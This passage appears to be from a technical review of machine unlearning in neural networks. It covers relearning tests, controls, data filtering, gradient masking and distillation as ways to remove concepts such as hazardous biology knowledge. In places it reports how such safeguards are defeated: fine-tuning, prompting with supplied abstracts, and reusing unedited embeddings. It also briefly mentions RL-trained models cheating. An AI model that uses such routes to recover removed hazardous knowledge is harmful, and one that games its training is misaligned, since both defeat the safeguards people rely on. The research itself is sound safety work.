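Suppose an engineer edits a model until its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter falls from 85% to 30%, and fine-tuning on a few chapters then raises it to 70%. Facts that survived the edit may account for some of the rise, but the chapters also contain answers. To separate the two, an experimenter can take a control model trained on the same data except the novels and fine-tune it on the same chapters for the same number of steps. If the control reaches 60%, surviving knowledge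 has to explain only the remaining 10 points. If the control reaches 75%, the edit has made the model worse at learning about the novels than a model that never knew them, and the test cannot show whether the edit also deleted anything.

Relearning speed is also hard to interpret. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that the number of training steps a model takes to relearn information means little without a reliable baseline. Some developers deliberately make models slow to fine-tune, so slow relearning does not prove that the information was deleted.

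Training a large control model from scratch without the erased facts costs about as much as training the original. Experimenters therefore often fine-tune a model on made-up facts, erase those facts, and use a model without that fine-tuning as the control. Alternatively, they retrain on some of the erased facts and test the others, much as Hinton and Plaut did with random pairs of patterns.

### A feature hidden behind a threshold

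In a small enough network, an experimenter can follow a removed concept through every weight. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct all 16. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The features share four dimensions, so their directions overlap. In the extreme case, called an antipodal pair, two features A and B have exactly opposite directions, so they affect the four hidden numbers only through the difference between their strengths.

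Deleting B's direction from an antipodal pair deletes A as well. If the directions overlap less, a linear edit can remove B and keep A, but at a cost. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. The edit P has to satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. The part of u perpendicular to v is u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The edit turns it into

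P(u − ρv) = Pu − ρPv = u

which has length 1. P therefore stretches this vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. Interference from other features along the same direction grows by the same factor. For an antipodal pair, ρ is −1 and no such edit exists.

A network can stop reporting B without any edit of this kind. Its readout for B computes a score from the hidden numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Samanta and colleagues trained the readout to suppress B while keeping the encoder (the weights that compress the input) fixed. They measured detection as the probability that the output ranks a random input with B above a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. In 30 networks with an antipodal pair, suppression lowered detection from 0.853 to 0.504 and did not change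 the error on A. LEACE lowered detection to 0.502 but more than doubled the error on A.

The suppressed networks still encoded B. In a larger set of 100 antipodal networks, Samanta and colleagues changed B's bias back to its value before suppression, and detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. Relearning cannot explain this, because changing the bias adds the same amount to every score and leaves their order unchanged. The scores must already have been higher for inputs with B, but suppression had pushed nearly all of them below zero, where the output is always zero. The recovery was only partial, since the restored networks detected 35.5% of the inputs with B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

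Another intervention made the output for B larger without recovering the concept. Suppose the score is 0.5 when only B is present and −0.5 when only A is, and suppression has set the bias to −1. The totals are −0.5 and −1.5, so the output is zero in both cases. Setting the bias back to zero gives the correct outputs, 0.5 and 0. Keeping the bias at −1 and taking the absolute value of the totals gives 0.5 and 1.5. This raises the output for B by the same amount, but the output is now larger when only A is present. In the trained networks, this intervention gave a detection score of 0.159, far below chance. A relearning test therefore has to include inputs without the concept.

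Restoring the bias stopped working when the encoder could change during suppression. With the encoder learning as fast as the readout, the length of B's encoder weights fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave a detection score of only 0.501. To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues took networks suppressed with a fixed encoder, let the encoder change, and trained only the 15 other outputs. B's weights shrank to 0.0025, although nothing in this training penalised B's own output. When they repeated the training with B absent from the inputs, the weights stayed at 0.2. B varies independently of the other features, so its contribution to the shared hidden numbers only adds noise to the reconstruction of those features, and training reduces that noise by shrinking B's weights.

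Even this did not delete B. A linear probe on the hidden numbers scored close to chance, but a more flexible decision-tree probe scored about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little random noise to the hidden numbers lowered the decision-tree probe's score to about 0.50. The encoder had reduced B to around 1% of its former size, small enough for the noise to hide but still readable from the exact values.

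### Clauses that return without being taught

Samanta and colleagues restored a value they had saved before suppression, but ordinary retraining has no saved value to copy. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of ordinary retraining in two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. Each network learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and had to answer "true" whenever at least one clause held. A clause appears in the first layer as a group of strongly positive weights from its inputs.

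The researchers treated each clause as a concept and erased it in three ways. Gradient ascent reverses training to increase the error on examples of the clause. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data without the clause.

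They tuned each method until the network no longer recognised the erased clause but still recognised the others. They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded how many epochs each took to recognise the erased clause 80% of the time. The table gives the medians. The distance column compares the direction of the clause's weights before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

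| Method | Distance from the old weights | Retraining on the erased clause | Retraining on all clauses | Retraining on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of networks never) |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never) |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 17 | Never | Never |

The distilled student is a rough control for a network never trained on the clause. It never recognised the clause after retraining on the other clauses, so those data alone do not teach the clause. The networks edited by the other two methods did recover it from the same data, so their recovery must have depended on something the edits left behind. Relearning from the clause itself took 7 epochs after gradient ascent and 17 for the student, a saving of 59% by Ebbinghaus's measure.

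The student is an imperfect control because it failed to learn the clause even from data that covered every clause. Kodama and colleagues suggest that it had developed a new code for the other clauses, which could not easily accommodate another. Some of the 59% may therefore reflect the student's difficulty learning the clause rather than knowledge that survived gradient ascent.

Training on other clauses can restore a missing one either because the edit was so slight that almost any disturbance could undo it, or because retraining pushes the weights back towards their old values. Kodama and colleagues compared the weight changes during retraining with the change that would exactly reverse the erasure. After task-vector erasure, 99 to 100% of the movement in the erased clause's weights lay along the line of exact reversal, even when the retraining data were unrelated to that clause. If four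 weights moved in a random direction, the average would be about 42%.

This is good evidence against random drift. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line, but the clause's return suggests that they moved back. However, the weights for the clauses the researchers meant to keep moved along the same line by nearly the same amount. Retraining therefore seems to have reversed the whole edit, including the erasure of the clause.

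Further training on permitted material can therefore make an erasure either more or less complete. It revived the target in the clause networks but weakened it in those of Samanta and colleagues, probably because B kept appearing in the inputs and disturbing the other outputs, so shrinking it reduced the training loss. In the clause networks, gradient ascent and task vectors had barely changed the weights, and the old values still suited the remaining clauses.

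### Retraining on the whole task

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) reports the best-known relearning result for language models. The researchers fine-tuned three small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To remove the concept of location names, they ranked all neurons by how differently each one responded to such names and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the original task. The table shows the F1 score for all types of name in two of the models. The score is high only if a model finds most names and raises few false alarms.

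| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained most of its score in two epochs of retraining, but the retraining data contained many labelled place names. The pruned model could have relearned the task with the half of its neurons that remained. Two epochs is not obviously fast, since the original fine-tuning took only three. It would be fairer to compare the pruned model with one of the same reduced size that had never learned the task.

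Lo and colleagues included random pruning to check whether the rapid recovery was specific to concept neurons, but they report it for DistilGPT2, so it is not a baseline for the DistilBERT result. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did far more harm than removing the location neurons, which suggests that the selected half was not especially important for the task. The model without location neurons recovered sooner, but it had also lost much less performance. After eight epochs, it scored well above its level before pruning, so it was still learning the task during retraining.

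The experiment gives some evidence of where a relearned concept goes. DistilBERT's location neurons were most concentrated in the last layer before pruning, and two layers earlier after retraining. Neurons that took on the concept had tended to represent something similar before. One that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" too. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose. If the link holds, an engineer who deletes every neuron for a concept leaves behind neurons for similar concepts, which can easily learn the deleted one even if no copy of it survives.

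### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out reteaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let C be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let θ' be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(θ'; C) = 0

A fact, such as the year of an event, is perfectly erased from a network's weights if the edited weights would have the same distribution even if the training text had given a different year. This is the condition for perfect erasure from activations, applied to weights.

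Nobody can calculate how much information about erased facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They try to erase a set of independent facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. The model can't infer the tested facts from the retraining facts, but retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold answers. If the model then answers the test questions correctly, the information must have still been in its weights after the erasure.

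They applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of their data sets covered facts from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic subjects and hazardous knowledge. They compared three unlearning methods. The first combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on material to keep. The second, RMU, trains the model to produce scrambled internal activations on the unwanted material. The third trains the model on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

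The recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For all three methods and all three data sets, it was at least 88% when the unlearning had done little harm to other abilities. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the edited model scores about 70%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the edited model has regained about 45 of the 55 points above chance, or roughly four-fifths.

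Retraining restored high accuracy on the historical dates even after RMU, an unlearning method, was made so strong that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%. An unlearning method can therefore do broad damage to a model without deleting the facts it targets.

The results were different for facts that the researchers had added themselves, by fine-tuning the model on randomly generated names and birth years, before erasing them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned these facts reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods left little that this test could recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Experiments that erase recently added facts may therefore make a method look more thorough than it is on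 knowledge from the original training.

They also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until it was 98% accurate, and then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the erased birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other erased birthdays brought it back to 83%.

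A negative result would be less conclusive. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others, and the test would miss knowledge that was still there. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because it requires facts that are independent, so that learning some does not help with the others. Deeb and Roger had no control model that had never been trained on the real facts, so their conclusion about those facts depends on this independence. The conclusion is most convincing for the dates, since knowing when one event happened rarely reveals the exact year of another.

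### Questions with the same form

Retraining can restore erased knowledge even when the retraining text contains none of the erased facts. Researchers call this benign relearning. The usual explanation was that the text covered a related topic. In the BLUR benchmark, text closely related to the erased subject restored more knowledge than loosely related text, which restored more than filler.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The BLUR data sets differ in size, so one pass through a larger set gives the model more updates. Recovery also fluctuates during retraining and can peak before the end of the pass. When they retrained on each data set for the same number of steps and compared the best results, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum"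 worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. They measured recovery in these tests by how closely the wording matched the original model's answers, so the score could also rise if retraining merely repaired damaged sentence structure.

In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They took a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the full set and made it unlearn ten authors. They then retrained it either on other questions about those ten, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. They also used a stricter measure, counting an erased name as recovered only if the model gave it exactly.

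For all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions that had the same form but were about different authors restored more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the questions about the same authors restored no names, even though those questions contained the names. Retraining on the questions about different authors restored names after a few updates. Those questions could not have taught the model the missing names, so the names must have survived the unlearning.

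To explain this, the researchers divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning reduced the probability of the template faster than that of the name, because the target answers had similar templates and the updates for different authors reinforced one another on that shared wording. A model that can no longer produce the template never gets to the name. Retraining on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then produce the unlearned name again.

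They then rewrote the questions in many forms before unlearning, which forced the method to act on the names more directly. After 50 steps, retraining on the same name questions no longer recovered any names, and the model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors. The improvement is real, but the second test was easier to pass because the retraining questions were less similar to those used in unlearning. Other retraining data might still recover the names.

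### Recovery without retraining

If knowledge returns without any change to the weights, retraining cannot have taught it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU into four more languages and erased facts about two authors at a time. The effect often depended on the language. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English answered 93% of the English questions about the erased authors correctly. Unlearning in English lowered this by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in Chinese lowered it by only 7.

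The researchers compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, where different languages share representations, had changed little. Most of the difference was in the later layers, which produce the wording. They reduced this difference to a single direction and used it to shift the activations back while the unlearned model ran. This recovered about 50% of the erased knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, across languages.

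One direction cannot contain the separate answers to 40 questions, so most of the answers must have come from the model. This is less surprising given that Xiang and colleagues' main unlearning method trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know", which does little to remove the answers. They also needed the model from before the unlearning to calculate the direction, so someone who has only the edited model could not recover the answers this way.

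Image generators show the same pattern, and the results are similarly hard to interpret. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that light fine-tuning brought back objects and styles that two popular methods, UCE and ESD, had erased from a text-to-image model. One of the tests used DreamBooth, which teaches a generator something new from a few pictures, so some of the recovery may be new learning. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) left the weights unchanged and searched for inputs that would make the model draw the erased concept. After erasure with UCE, the search raised the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept from 4.4% to 71.2%. After erasure with gradient ascent, the share stayed at 0.6%, but the model also did much worse on unrelated concepts, at 52.2% compared with 75.0% for UCE.

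### Edits that resist relearning

Two studies from 2026 report edits that are much more resistant to retraining. Suslik and colleagues argue that earlier methods failed partly because they did not edit the token embeddings. Their method, EMBER, decomposes the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share, identifies the features that belong to the concept, and subtracts them from the relevant tokens' embeddings. They combined EMBER with RMU, CRISP and a method of their own that removes concept-related directions from the MLP weights. The table shows average multiple-choice accuracy for 18 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, where random guessing would give 25%.

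| Method | After erasure | After fine-tuning on paragraphs about the concept |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| MLP directions with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU with EMBER and RMU without it both scored just below chance after erasure, but after retraining on paragraphs about the concept, one version regained far more accuracy than the other. Accuracy right after an edit therefore poorly predicts how easily a model will relearn. The embeddings evidently matter for relearning, whether they store facts or only help the model retrieve them.

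Without a never-trained control, it is less clear that the edit in the last row deleted almost everything. If such a control had finished well above 35% after training on the same paragraphs, the edited model's low score would mean that it had trouble learning about the subject. This is plausible, because EMBER changes the input vectors for the concept's most characteristic words. The combined edit also lowered accuracy on related subjects, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter, from 92.4% to 76.4%.

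EMBER can also leave a complete second copy of what it removes. Some models, including Gemma, use the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score the next token. Suslik and colleagues edited only the copy used for reading, because even small changes to the one used for scoring badly damaged the model's text. The original vectors therefore remain in the scoring copy. Standard retraining did not appear to bring the concept back through them, but the researchers acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker could use them to get around the erasure.

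Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, changed how unlearning updates the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each number in a weight matrix separately. A spectral update treats the matrix as a whole. It breaks the gradient into independent patterns of change and gives each of them equal strength. If the gradient G has the decomposition UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the patterns, the update with step size η is

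change in weights = −η UVᵀ

This can be combined with any of the usual unlearning objectives. Choi and colleagues tested it on TOFU with gradient ascent, RMU and NPO. NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers but limits how strongly it does so. Each model was trained to unlearn a tenth of the data, then retrained on a random tenth of that portion. They measured how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest.

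Unlike most relearning studies, this one applied the same retraining to a control model that had learned only the data to keep. The control remained poor at completing the erased answers throughout. With NPO, the spectrally updated model stayed close to the control. With RMU, the erased answers became much easier to extract again from both the spectrally updated model and the ordinary one. For all three objectives, the spectrally updated model ended with less recovery than the ordinary one.

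Choi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how far the edit moves the model's activations. Spectral RMU moved them further than ordinary RMU did on the material to be forgotten, and a larger shift may take more retraining to undo. That fits the clause networks, where concepts came back most readily after edits that barely changed the weights. The match between spectral NPO and the control is the strongest sign in these language-model experiments that an edit can approach real removal. However, the facts were fictitious and learned through fine-tuning, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easiest to remove.

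## Models built without the concept

The control model in the spectral unlearning experiment lacked only a set of invented facts. To get a comparable control for knowledge that models acquire in ordinary training, researchers have to build a model that never learns it.

If a model built without the concept matches an ordinary one on everything else, then some set of weights lacks the concept but keeps the other abilities. An unlearning method that falls short has failed to find such weights. The model also provides a baseline for relearning speed. If an edited model relearns the concept no faster than this one learns it, its relearning speed gives no evidence that it retained the concept.

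### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dual-use biology out of their models by filtering the training text. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. For the bulk of the text, they discarded every flagged document, or 8.4% of the total. The final training phase used more specialised text. There, one version of the filter again discarded every flagged document, which removed 9.4%, while another passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and discarded only 5.0%.

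The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no decline on unrelated subjects.

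They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that its activations on unwanted text become perpendicular to the original ones. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The knowledge had probably survived circuit breaking, as in other cases of benign relearning.

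Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving biology. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that level as a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it with RMU.

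The two studies measured different things, since predicting medical prose takes vocabulary and style as well as facts. But medicine also turns up in documents about other subjects, and a document filter leaves those passages in. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that quoted it. A document-filtered model is therefore not quite equivalent to one that was never trained on medicine.

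Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. In one version, the model sees the medical words but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces each of these words. The first version required 3 times as many tokens of retraining as RMU, and the second required 13 times as many. Before any retraining, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the nearest subject, but not in more distant ones.

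Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding any text that looks remotely medical, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which were trained on text without toxic and other harmful material, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any kind of text.

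### Confining a concept to chosen weights

An engineer can keep text about a subject in the training data but reserve some of the model's weights for that subject, steer what the model learns about it into them, and set them to zero after training. Cloud and colleagues tried this in *Gradient Routing* (2024) on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Whenever the text contained one of 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" or "DNA", they directed the resulting updates to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. These tokens were enough to localise part of a much wider subject. After the researchers deleted those neurons and retrained the model on some virology text, its prediction loss was still 0.182 higher on biology papers related to weapons, but only 0.032 higher on general text.

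Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats training text in three ways:

| Training text | Weights active during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
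| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle row prepares the network for the deletion, because the other weights practise working without the reserved ones.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting these, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. They fine-tuned two filtered models and one edited with RMU in the same way.

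| Method | Fine-tuning steps to catch up | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking reduced the model's general knowledge by about as much as a 5 or 6% cut in training compute would. That loss may explain the masked model's small lead over the model trained with the weaker filter. When Shilov and colleagues instead compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, the relearning curves of the masked model and the model with the weaker filter eventually converged.

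Masking's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In another experiment, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. With a filter, the final model would have trained on all 144 million of those unlabelled tokens. With masking, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7% (0.965/144). Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

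Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect, which they call absorption. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text should mostly change those weights too. Measurements partly confirm this prediction. Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, but it changed the remaining weights almost as much as English did. The size of the updates therefore can't fully explain the low leakage, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that their direction matters. In this experiment, the embeddings learned from both languages and stayed in the model, so the deletion did not remove everything that Spanish had shaped.

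Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each restricted subject, and a developer can switch the modules on or off for different users. They report results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute that it needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the tested model. In a test on children's stories, a GRAM model without its deadline module scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, and a model trained without such stories scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

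The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The shared weights learned from about half the batches on these subjects, yet deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering did. Deletion also resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject about as well as filtering, whereas a model edited after training recovered almost completely. That model was edited using MaxEnt, which makes predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. But the fine-tuning used about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test.

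In models with up to 5 billion parameters, the deficit relative to an ordinary model of the same size grew with scale. Roland and colleagues note, however, that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. When the team hid half of the labels, GRAM removed far more than filtering did.

Random gaps in the labels are easier to tolerate than systematic ones, such as a classifier that misses every document in a certain style. Some evidence from a different setting suggests that localisation can cope with systematic gaps too. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used localisation to remove cheating from models trained with reinforcement learning, and it worked even though their detector always missed certain kinds of cheating.

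These methods require an engineer to decide before training which subjects to make removable. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) loosens this requirement by assigning every source of text its own subset of a shared pool of neurons, so that an engineer can later delete any one source. But if a fact appears in many sources, deleting one would presumably leave the fact in the model.

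### Distilling a suppressed model

As a third route, developers who already have a trained model can use it as the teacher for a student network, as in the distillation of the clause networks. What the student inherits depends on the student's starting weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with 100-million-parameter language models. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A randomly initialized network learned to match the control in the same way. When they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the randomly initialized network was about as slow as the control.

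Both students had the same teacher and behaved almost identically before the relearning test, so the difference in how fast they relearned must come from their starting weights. Even if an edited model behaves exactly like one never trained on the unwanted subject, that does not show that the edit removed the knowledge.

A developer who had a model never trained on Korean could use it directly, so Lee and colleagues looked for another model to distill from. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with an ordinary unlearning method, which needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, and distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. The distilled models relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

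The student can only be as free of the unwanted concept as its teacher's outputs are. In a similar experiment, the team tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The teacher made with MaxEnt correctly answered 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems, while the one made with RMU correctly answered 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt teacher's student. If the few labelled examples don't cover part of a subject and that part still appears in the teacher's outputs, the student will presumably learn it too.

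Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. If θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random weights, the damaged model is

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

With α = 0, the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1, the network restarts from random weights. In one of the main comparisons, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so a weight of 0.10 combined with a random value of 0.05 becomes 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.043. At this setting, the damage consists mostly of shrinking every weight, and the team found that shrinking alone can also work.

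They measured robustness on a scale between suppression alone and retraining on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

P is how well each model performs on the unwanted material after relearning. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and an α of 0.2 already helped. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much compute.

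Results on a larger model were less impressive. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with an α of 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, the model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They blame insufficient repair, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full repair would close the gap at that size. Damage also doesn't guarantee removal, because the concept can still come back quickly if enough of the old structure remains.

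### Inferring or reading what was withheld

Filtering, localisation and distillation limit what a model learns directly about a subject, but the model may be able to work out the rest. Let C be a withheld fact, D the text that remains after filtering and θ the trained weights. Training computes θ from D and random choices unrelated to C, so the data processing inequality gives

I(θ; C) ≤ I(D; C)

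If C is a stranger's birthday and D contains no information about it, the right-hand side is zero, so the left is too. But if C is how a particular virus spreads, papers on related viruses and textbooks on cells narrow down the answer, so the right-hand side is positive. The weights may then contain some information about C even if the filter made no mistakes.

The other two routes lack even this guarantee. In selective gradient masking, the reserved weights are active while the rest of the network learns from unlabelled text, so they can influence what it learns. A distilled student learns from a teacher that once had the concept. Traces of the concept could therefore reach the final weights even if the remaining text contained no clues to it.

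Language models can combine scattered clues without anyone prompting them to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. A single distance only places the city on a circle, but several together identify it. The models could then name the city as Paris, although no training example did. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) stresses that models could also apply such conclusions in tasks unlike their training tasks.

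Later studies found related effects. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether models that had read descriptions of invented chatbots could identify a chatbot from sample replies, and GPT-4o identified at least one. Most of the other results concern behaviour. For example, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then acted in general as if it lived in that century.

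In these experiments, the models had already learned a great deal about Paris or the nineteenth century and only had to make the connection. A model trained without virology would have to reconstruct the subject matter, which is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models evidently failed to do this, since they scored at chance when they had to rate answers separately. But those models had only 6.9 billion parameters and no training in following instructions or reasoning at length, so their failure is weak evidence of what a much more capable model could derive. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at larger scales, if models learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

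O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the withheld knowledge when a prompt supplied it, since reading an answer is easier than inferring it. The test had 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, because it disrupts how a model processes such text whether or not the model knows the subject. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt.

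In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one participant argued that removal is worthwhile even if a model can rebuild the missing knowledge from its prompt. The model would first have to process a lot of virology, which takes computing power, and a company that runs the model on its own servers could notice the material and intervene. Once people can download the weights, the company can no longer see their prompts.

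## Is complete removal impossible? The arguments, premise by premise

Filtered models show that a network can lack a subject and still be useful, but they don't show that anyone can remove a subject from a network that already has it. Two arguments suggest that complete removal is impossible. One draws on how genes and brains recover from damage, and the other on how networks store and relearn information.

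### The argument from biology

Genes and brains restore lost functions through redundancy and degeneracy. Artificial networks have both properties, so they will restore concepts that engineers erase.

The premises have some support. *Augmenting learning in neuro-embodied systems through neurobiological first principles* (2024) describes degeneracy as a fundamental property of living systems, from genetic structures and metabolic pathways to neural circuits. Language models also have backup heads and spare groups of knowledge neurons. But recovery often fails even in biology, so even if the analogy were perfect, it would show only that erased concepts often return. The word "restore" also covers several different processes.

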